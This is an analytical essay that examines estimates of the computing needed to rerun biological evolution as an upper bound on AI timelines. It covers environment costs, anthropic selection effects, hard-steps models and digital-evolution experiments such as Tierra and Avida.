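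Cotra meant the anchor as a soft upper bound. If human engineers can search for a good brain at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should need no more computing than it used. She thought they could search more efficiently. The number of worms depends on how much food there is, and no engineer would choose a population that large if every member cost money. Survival is also a noisy test of a brain, since a clever animal can still die through bad luck. Cotra gave the anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, which had a central date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, calls that date no longer plausible.

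Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar count in 2012. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. That gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, which they imagined simulating for a billion years.

They left open how detailed each simulated neuron should be. Their simple model needs 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, while a model that lumps neurons together can need as little as a thousandth of that. A model that divides each neuron into many electrical compartments needs around 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. They wanted the whole simulation to finish within a year, which means running a billion times faster than real time, and concluded that the computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

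The bottom of this range looks too low. If simulating each of the 10²⁵ neurons takes 1 FLOP/s, then running them a billion times faster than real time takes 10³⁴ FLOP/s, not 10³¹. The least demanding version would then need 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, slightly above Cotra's figure.

Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, roughly a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. At Cotra's 30 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's count would give 10⁴³ FLOP. So the choice of animals changes the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, while the choice of neuron model can change it by ten.

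Shulman and Bostrom also expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection favours a better brain only if its benefits outweigh the extra food it needs and the slower growth it causes. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. A lot of selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Someone breeding for intelligence could skip most of this and set the creatures gradually harder tests.

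No one knows how much computing this would save, and their guess was "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would bring even their most demanding version down to about fifteen times the computing used to train GPT-4, but a saving of 5 would leave it at 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

Starting the simulation later in evolutionary history would also reduce the computing needed. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates that simulating 100,000 generations of a million individuals, roughly the evolution of our own species, would take 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ FLOP. A million generations of a billion individuals, representing the evolution of mammals, would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴³. Both estimates allow 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP for each life, but they don't include the computing needed to produce the starting point. To replay the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, the builder would first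 need a working simulated ape, which nobody has.

### Paying for a world

All of these estimates cover only the computing needed to simulate brains. But a brain needs something to react to, and natural selection needs a world in which some animals do better than others. Simulating that world would take additional computing.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's figure in 2022. He gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. The computer that trained it had to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Simulating a Go board takes little computing, but simulating the Earth might take a lot.

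Jennifer Lin made a similar objection in a review of Cotra's report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, rerunning evolution would need a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. Lin thought virtual reality was already good enough that building the environment would not hold up progress. However, she thought running it might take a significant share of the total computing, though she did not say how much.

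She also pointed out that the program would need as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution searched. Brains are full of feedback loops, and their wiring changes over a lifetime, so nobody knows how to write down the full set of designs. If the program can't represent any design that would be intelligent, more computing won't help it find one.

Sempere suggested two yardsticks for the cost of the world. One was *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape made of blocks. A computer that meets the game's recommended specification can do about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The other was a simulation of the Earth as precise as current models of the atmosphere. To put a number on this, Ahuja and Schmidt used a global weather simulation that ran on a Japanese supercomputer with a top speed of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. They then imagined running each machine for all of Cotra's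 10¹⁶ seconds:

*Minecraft*: 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Atmosphere: 4.1 × 10¹³ × 10¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The second figure is too high even for the weather, because the supercomputer could simulate a day in about 25 minutes. At 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per simulated day, a billion years of weather would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The correction hardly matters, though, because even 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only four trillionths of Cotra's total of 10⁴¹.

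This doesn't settle the matter, because one *Minecraft* session is not enough for a planet. If 10²¹ worms shared it, each would get one floating-point operation about every sixty years, and *C. elegans* lives for only a few weeks. Giving each worm its own session would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times as much as simulating all the brains.

The weather model covers a planet but contains nothing alive. It has no plants to eat and no predators to escape, so a better brain would bring no advantage.

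Cotra noted in her report that when a model learns from text, pictures or video, its environment takes almost no computing to run. For programs that learn to play video games, her understanding was that the game and the program need roughly similar amounts of computing. She expected the programs to need more in future, though she wasn't confident.

One point in her favour is that an animal's surroundings consist largely of other animals, whose brains are already counted. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so the hard part of its environment, its opponent, took no more computing than another copy of the player.

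### A graphics card for every hundred square metres

One commenter on Sempere's post tried to show that a good enough world would fit into Cotra's total. Her brains cost 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so spending another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s on the world would hardly change an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre

A ten-metre square would then get 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides. The commenter thought this would probably be enough for detailed physics. A builder could save more computing power by simulating a smaller planet, or by directing the power to wherever the creatures were.

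Sempere doubted that a planet would divide up so neatly. Animals wander from one square to the next, so the simulation has to match what leaves one square with what enters its neighbour. Moving computing power around also makes it harder to keep the world consistent, because a place that has received little computing power must still make sense when an animal returns to it. He also worried that the simulation would take too long. Creatures that keep affecting one another are hard to simulate separately, so a builder might have enough computing power in total and still wait decades for the result.

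Another participant noted that Cotra expected training to require less computing as learning algorithms improve. Software that simulates physics may not improve as fast, in which case simulating the world would take up a growing share of the total computing.

The commenter also considered a less favourable case, in which the planet's 10²¹ worms share the graphics cards, with about 200 million worms to each card and only a few thousand FLOP/s per worm. Giving every worm its own modest graphics card would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The commenter didn't think the worms mattered that much and preferred to count ten billion human-sized creatures, each of which could have a nearly photorealistic world.

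That may be right, but it is an awkward defence of 10⁴¹, because that figure comes from the worms' brains. If evolution could have produced intelligence without worms, the estimate shouldn't include their brains, and if it needed them, the simulation must also include an environment for them. By the end of the exchange, the commenter granted that the environment might add as many as six orders of magnitude.

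Shulman and Bostrom considered giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world, so that no environment would have to be simulated. But the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild, which nobody knows how to arrange. They also could not live any faster than animals do, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

### Simulating every atom

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose thought that Cotra had counted the wrong thing. Over one lifetime, the activity of a brain makes its owner more capable. Over evolutionary time, the thing that improves is DNA, and a brain affects that only by helping its owner to survive and reproduce. Hearts and stomachs do the same. So the computing done by evolution should include whole organisms and their surroundings, and because DNA is a molecule, the blogger proposed to simulate them at the level of molecules:

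10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The original post gives the total as 10⁷⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt suspected a typing error and used 10⁶⁰, the actual product of the factors. It looks more like an arithmetic mistake, since the blogger also gave the number of atoms as 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁴ and described the total as about 10³⁰ times Cotra's, which fits 10⁷⁰ but not 10⁶⁰.

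The factor of 10⁶ has no derivation. Ten billion people weigh about 7 × 10¹¹ kilograms, so a million times as much is 7 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. That is far more than the mass of everything alive, but only about a seventh of the atmosphere's mass and a tiny fraction of the oceans'.

The assumption of one FLOP per atom per second is much less accurate, and the blogger admitted that it was probably a serious underestimate. Protein simulations use steps of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, and even one FLOP per atom per step would raise the total to 10⁷⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10⁴³ FLOP/s for simulating a brain molecule by molecule also implies a higher total. Since 7 × 10¹⁷ kilograms is the weight of about 5 × 10¹⁷ brains, simulating that much matter at the same rate for 10¹⁶ seconds would take about 5 × 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

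A clever programmer could avoid much of this computing. The inside of a rock hardly changes and is much like the inside of other rocks, so one calculation could serve for many rocks. Living tissue allows fewer such shortcuts, at least if the simulation has to stay at the molecular level.

The blogger argued only that a ceiling based on evolution should be much higher than Cotra's, not that AI was impossible. Engineers already have working brains to learn from, so they would probably never need that much computing.

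### Starting from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid deciding what to simulate. He treated the whole Earth as a computer and asked how much computing its energy supply could support. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. To convert joules into computing, he used the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which physicists call Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. A year of sunlight would therefore pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

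Erdil then reduced this number in several ways:

- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit.
- Evolution uses only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the Earth's energy.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, so each erasure costs a hundred times more.

These reductions total between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's answer uses 11, which leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The full range of reductions would give a total of 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

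This method is attractive because physicists know the energy supply well, so nobody has to guess how many worms there were. But it isn't clear what the answer measures. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, but most of the energy that reaches the Earth warms the ground, evaporates water and moves air. Ahuja and Schmidt could not say whether the decay of dead matter or the extinction of a species should count as information processing.

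Another estimate also starts from the energy in sunlight but converts it to computation differently. It assumes that a human gets more computing out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so applying human efficiency to all the sunlight should give a safe upper limit. The result is about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if human efficiency is based on the energy a person eats, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ if it is based on the energy the brain alone consumes. Both are below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

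I would not put much weight on these figures. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10³³ joules. A body that runs on 100 watts and has a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times Ahuja and Schmidt's answer, so they must have made further reductions that their text does not explain. They posted the work as a draft that might not be fully checked.

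They also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, which is a more basic reason for caution and applies to Erdil's estimate too. A waterfall needs only the energy of the falling water, but a computer calculating the path of every drop may need far more. So even if the Earth's energy supply limits how much computing evolution did, it doesn't limit how much a simulation of evolution would need.

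### The electricity bill

Winfield calculates in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* that a simulated robot with about 100 artificial neurons uses around 2,000 times as much power as a one-milligram organism. The real gap is probably larger, because he spread the 90 joules used for each robot over the whole ten-hour experiment, although the computer spent an average of less than half a second on each one.

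Winfield wanted to counter the idea, which he attributed to Chalmers and others, that artificial evolution would spare people the hard work of producing advanced AI. He began by setting an upper limit on the energy used by natural evolution, which he calculated as all the energy that plants, algae and bacteria had ever captured from sunlight. The total was 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about ten billion times the energy people used in 2010.

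For a lower limit, Winfield counted only the direct ancestors of humans. He divided their history into seven stages, from single cells to hominids, and estimated the number of generations, the population size and the energy an individual used before reproducing at each stage. He gives the total as about 8,000 exajoules, but the figures in his table work out to about 800 exajoules. The lower figure is roughly a year and a half of human energy use.

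The two limits are nearly ten orders of magnitude apart because the lower one leaves out every species that was not an ancestor of humans. Our ancestors ate plants and insects, and many plants needed insects to pollinate them. Winfield thinks nobody can ever find out how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to evolve, because the species shaped one another.

His upper limit also allows a rough check on the estimates based on sunlight. If all the energy that life ever captured had gone into computing at the efficiency of a human body, it would have powered about 6 × 10⁴³ FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is well within that limit.

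For artificial evolution, Winfield started from the most complex robot controllers that people had evolved so far, which had perhaps 100 neurons. An experiment might test 100 controllers in each of 1,000 generations. A workstation could do this in ten hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules, roughly what an adult eats in a day. In general,

E = g × p × e

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. Judging by the number of synapses, Winfield estimated that e would be 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times greater for a creature with a brain as complex as a human's.

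With the same number of creatures, the experiment would then take between 0.09 and 9 exajoules. The world used 539 exajoules in 2010, so this is less than 2 per cent of a year's use, which is a lot of energy but not an impossible amount. But 100,000 creatures is a very small experiment. Winfield's hominid stage has 400,000 generations of 1,000 individuals. Even if it started from an ape, a simulation on that scale would take between 360 and 36,000 exajoules, and the higher figure is 67 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate.

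Winfield expected the true figure to be many orders of magnitude higher, because complex creatures take longer to test and he thought they would evolve only in an ecosystem of other evolving species. But computers now use less energy per FLOP than when he wrote. Unlike an estimate in FLOP, his estimate in joules will keep going out of date as efficiency improves.

### The coarsest world that would work

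The table puts the estimates side by side. It leaves out Winfield's, which are in joules.

| Estimate | What it pays for | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* | Human evolution only, starting from an ape | 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | All sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body, with further reductions | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | All nervous systems, counted as worms | 10⁴¹ |
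| Cotra, plus Sempere's yardsticks | The same, with one *Minecraft* session or one model of the atmosphere | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | All nervous systems, counted as insects, with neuron models from crude to detailed | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | All sunlight, at reduced efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Commenter's less favourable case | Cotra's worms, each with a graphics card | 10⁴⁸ |
| Meandering Moose | Living things and some surroundings, at one FLOP per atom per second | 10⁶⁰ |

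Even without the late start, the estimates differ by some twenty orders of magnitude. Nearly all of this difference comes from not knowing how coarse a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's range similarly depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Uncertainty about the history of life explains little of the difference between the estimates, since the two neuron counts differ only by a factor of thirty.

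Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed simulated world that would work, then gave up. They considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out microorganisms, which greatly influenced human evolution. They considered a small region under a dome, but conditions inside would depend on the climate outside. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations. Skipping the periods in which little happened would save time, but nobody knows which periods mattered little to the evolution of intelligence.

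They also noticed that the search undermined the main appeal of the evolution anchor, which is that it is based on something that really happened. Once the builder starts to remove oceans, microbes or quiet periods, the total becomes a guess about what evolution could have done without.

The real world is the only one known to have produced intelligence, and simulating even part of it atom by atom would take something like 10⁷⁵ FLOP. Simulating the environment could take little computing if Shulman and Bostrom are right that a purpose-built world would work better than a copy of nature. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound only if a world that takes far less computing than an atom-by-atom simulation would be sufficient, and only if a single run would be enough.

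## Whether one success on Earth shows how hard the search was

A builder who pays for one run of evolution might end up with nothing cleverer than a worm. Suppose that each run costs C and has a probability p of producing intelligence. If the runs are independent, the builder will need 1/p of them on average:

expected cost = C ÷ p

If each run has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the expected compute rises from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴² FLOP, and there is still a 35 per cent chance that the first ten runs all fail. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected compute is 10⁵¹ FLOP.

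Evolution produced intelligence on the one planet people have been able to examine closely, but this doesn't rule out a tiny p. Only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how likely it was, so people were bound to find that it had evolved on their own. This bias in the evidence is an example of a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

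Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would not expect to find it on their own planet, so the fact that bats have it is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. The same argument for intelligence is suspect, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to make the argument.

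### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

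Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. The easy hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 planets with life, and the hard hypothesis is that it evolves on 1 in 10 billion. If the universe has 10²² planets with life and all civilisations are the same size, there are 10²¹ civilisations under the easy hypothesis and 10¹² under the hard one.

With self-sampling, the odds stay even because every member of the reference class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. With self-indication, you multiply each hypothesis's probability by its number of observers, which makes the easy hypothesis a billion times as likely as the hard one.

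| Rule | Odds of easy to hard | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 5 billion × C |
| Self-indication | 1 billion to 1 | 20 × C |

Self-sampling gives such a high estimate of the computing required because half the probability remains on a hypothesis that requires ten billion runs. The estimate also assumes a large universe. If only a hundred planets had life, then under that hypothesis almost certainly none of them would produce intelligent life, so the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against it.

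The main objection to self-indication is that it settles a question about biology using almost no biological evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, the ordinary evidence could favour hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, and someone using the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not that hard. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. It doesn't favour intelligence arising everywhere at once, though, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, which includes an old planet and no sign of aliens.

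Nobody knows which reference class is right for self-sampling. If the class includes every animal that has experiences, human-level observers are a far smaller share of it when intelligence is hard to evolve. Finding yourself among them then favours the easy hypothesis by about a billion to one, the same ratio as under self-indication.

Self-sampling can also give strange predictions. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Under self-sampling, someone who finds themselves in one of the first ten rooms should be 99 per cent sure the coin landed heads. Similar reasoning about birth order suggests that people alive now are probably not near the beginning of a very long human history, so humanity may end fairly soon. This is the Doomsday Argument, and several philosophers have proposed self-indication as a way to avoid it.

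Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication removes the objection from selection effects, while under self-sampling the answer depends on the details of evolutionary history. They do not choose between the two rules.

### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Intelligence had to evolve among our ancestors for us to be here asking how hard it was to evolve. This selection effect doesn't require intelligence to evolve in other animal lineages, so it cannot explain cases where separate lineages evolved the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution.

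The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Chimpanzees are weaker evidence because they and humans had a common ancestor only about six million years ago, and probably inherited much of their intelligence from it. So apes (including humans), crows and octopuses provide three fairly independent cases.

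This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's, but the luck could have come earlier. The common ancestor already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and it may have had a less visible feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals inherited from a common ancestor.

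Evolution may also have needed luck to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. A crow's brain might work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thinking, much as a chess program can play very well but do nothing else. The lack of other animals at the human level is weaker evidence of such luck than it seems. Humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have helped drive many species to extinction, so a second such species would have had little chance to appear.

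### Picking five locks in an hour

Timing is another clue to how hard the search was. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) thought it odd that intelligence took about as long to appear as a star like the Sun lasts, since the two processes are unrelated.

Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, people should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and intelligence tends to appear late on the few where it does evolve. Carter chose the last explanation and proposed that evolution had to get through one or two "hard steps", each of which would on average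 take longer than the time available.

Suppose that n such steps must happen in order, that the planet stays habitable for a time T, and that the average waits, τ₁ to τₙ, are all much longer than T. The chance of completing them is then about

p ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. In successful attempts, each hard lock opens after about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. This would be true even of a lock that takes a million years on average. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as it took to open one hard lock.

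The Earth has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests four or five hard steps. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, gives a best guess of four. Many more would be surprising, because with n hard steps the chance of finishing as early as evolution did on Earth is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That is about 1 in 5 for seven steps and 1 in 3 billion for a hundred.

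This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, which makes p hard to estimate. If four steps each take ten times the habitable lifetime on average, p is about 4 in a million. If each takes a thousand times the habitable lifetime, p is about 4 in 100 trillion. A planet that succeeded would have much the same fossil record in both cases.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, applied similar reasoning to the dates of particular transitions. They began with deliberately vague assumptions about how long each transition takes, then updated them using the dates when the transitions happened. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". The size of that excess depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates give almost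 no way to tell an expected wait of ten Earth lifetimes from one of ten million, so they cannot rule out extremely long waits if the starting assumptions allow for them.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason why humans would have been delayed, but geologists can think of several. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps and that the delay was mostly the time the planet took to become suitable.

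The main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so it has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Animals and complex cells need less, but for roughly the first half of that history there was probably too little even for them.

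Mills and colleagues also question whether a step must have been hard if it happened only once, which is the usual evidence. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each may have happened more than once, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace. The first success may also have prevented later ones by taking over the available niches or changing the environment.

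Something like this could easily have happened with photosynthesis in complex cells. Biologists long thought that such cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so independently, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If these had lived a billion years earlier and died out, nobody would have suspected a second case.

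Mills and colleagues suggest using telescopes to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. They also grant that the rise of oxygen could have been a fluke, in which case the hard steps were geological.

If the evolution of intelligence on Earth depended on lucky geology, a simulation might not need the same luck. Its builder could put oxygen in the atmosphere from the start, or design creatures that don't breathe. The role of luck would make Earth's history harder to reproduce faithfully, but wouldn't necessarily make intelligence harder to evolve.

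### How much to add for luck

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil, who made the estimate from sunlight, raised the selection effect as a problem for all such estimates. He thought the estimated computing should be multiplied by 1/p, and worried that the bound may be worthless if nobody can say how small p is.

John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) replied that N separate searches are much less useful than one search N times as long. If Earth was the best of N planets, a builder might therefore need much less than N times the computing. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil combined this point with Hanson's model, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about 1 in 10²⁰ planets, and concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude. That would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

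In the hard-steps formula, p grows as Tⁿ while it is small, so one long search can do much better than many short ones. With six hard steps, ten separate runs make success about ten times as likely, but one run that lasts ten times as long makes it about a million times as likely. Evolution on Earth has to finish before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, but a simulated planet needs no deadline. If six equally hard steps gave each planet a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, a simulation without a deadline would complete them in about 4,000 habitable lifetimes on average, a correction of less than four orders of magnitude. If one step accounts for nearly all the difficulty, however, a long run is hardly better than many short ones.

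Erdil also gave a reason why the correction might be zero. In Hanson's model, the hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved within the last ten million years, they came too quickly to include a hard step. The lucky steps would then be earlier ones, such as the evolution of complex cells, that an AI builder doesn't need to repeat. Erdil said he was still unsure about this.

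His doubt seems justified. Shulman and Bostrom infer only that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and one could be enough to make p tiny. They also describe a kind of luck that the timing of evolution would not reveal. Perhaps nervous systems evolve easily, but whichever design comes first takes over, and few designs can ever support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then get stuck with a design that can't support it, while the lucky ones would develop intelligence on an ordinary schedule. A builder who started from the first simulated neurons could get stuck in the same way, and running the simulation for longer would not help.

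Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore an estimate of the compute needed for one run. Treating it as an upper bound on the compute needed to produce intelligence requires a further argument that p is not small. Convergent evolution provides part of that argument, covering the stretch from simple nervous systems to clever animals. The evidence is thinner for the stretch from clever animals to humans, so a cautious bound should include some allowance for luck. Erdil's six orders of magnitude is one such allowance, but it depends on Hanson's model and is not a proven maximum.

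## What evolution in small simulated worlds has produced

Nobody has enough computing power to simulate evolution at the scale Cotra estimated, but researchers have been running much smaller simulations for decades. They all work in much the same way. A programmer sets up a world with fixed rules and fills it with things that copy themselves, or that might come to do so. The copies occasionally contain errors. Space, energy or computing time is limited, so not every copy lasts, and the kinds that copy themselves most successfully become common.

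The programmer can choose whether to give evolution a goal. A genetic algorithm has one, usually a high score on some task. Without a goal, a creature only has to survive long enough to reproduce. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (Gregor and Besse, 2021) argues that this choice greatly affects the outcome. Evolution towards a goal tends to end with a few similar winners, whereas natural evolution produced creatures that live in very different ways. Even an obvious goal can have unintended results. For example, if the computer rewarded a predator for every birth, the predator might do best by killing its young and having more.

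### Parasites in a computer's memory

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated world without a goal, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built. Its creatures are short computer programs that compete for processor time, which serves as energy, and for memory, which serves as living space.

Ordinary programs evolve badly because almost any random change breaks them. Most computer languages, for example, refer to places in memory by their exact address, and one inserted instruction can make every later address wrong. Ray therefore invented an imaginary computer with its own language of 32 instructions. When a program jumps, the computer searches nearby for a matching pattern of blank instructions, much as protein molecules find each other by shape.

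He wrote the first creature himself, 80 instructions that could only copy themselves. Of these, 48 were blanks that served as patterns for jumps (Ray, 1995). He released the creature into a memory that held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such creatures, and copying errors then produced new variants.

Parasites soon evolved that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. Other creatures became immune to them, and then hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray also reported creatures that depended on cooperation and others that cheated the cooperators. He had programmed none of this. He wanted to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and he acknowledged that Tierra fell far short of it.

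### Rewarding the steps on the way

In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami calls Tierra "a proof of concept." He wanted a digital world in which he could run controlled experiments, as biologists do with bacteria. His group's program, Avida, also starts with a hand-written creature that copies itself, but an Avida creature can gain extra processor time by doing logical calculations.

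In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. They rewarded creatures for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a creature's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a creature has to read two strings of 32 ones and zeros and mark every position where they agree. The language that creatures' programs are written in has only one built-in logical operation, "not and". EQU requires using it at least five times, along with instructions to move data around. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

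Each population began with 3,600 identical creatures that could not perform any of the nine functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
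| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more different programs than those in the first row, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so a search without intermediate rewards had almost no chance of success. No particular intermediate step was essential, since EQU still evolved when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded.

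Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation and found that EQU appeared at the 111th step. The step just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the creature's fitness by more than half, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this path. Only two creatures ever had that version of the program. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first creature to perform EQU, it could no longer do so.

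A run of this kind executes about 10¹⁰ of the creatures' instructions, which a modern laptop can do easily. The experiment worked because its rewards led step by step from easy functions to a hard one, EQU. The researchers could design these steps because they already knew what EQU was and how to build it from simpler functions.

Evolution in Avida has also produced an ability that helped fitness only indirectly. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put digital creatures in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. One population evolved a way to count its steps.

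### Programs that nobody wrote

Ray and Adami's group each started with a self-copying program they had supplied. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether one would arise on its own. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and split it again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing rewarded them for doing so.

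The memory initially contained only random bytes. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the memory, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Takeovers also happened without random mutations, and only 3 runs in 1,000 had one within the first 128 rounds. The researchers concluded that self-copiers came mainly from programs rewriting one another, rather than from lucky starting bytes or mutations.

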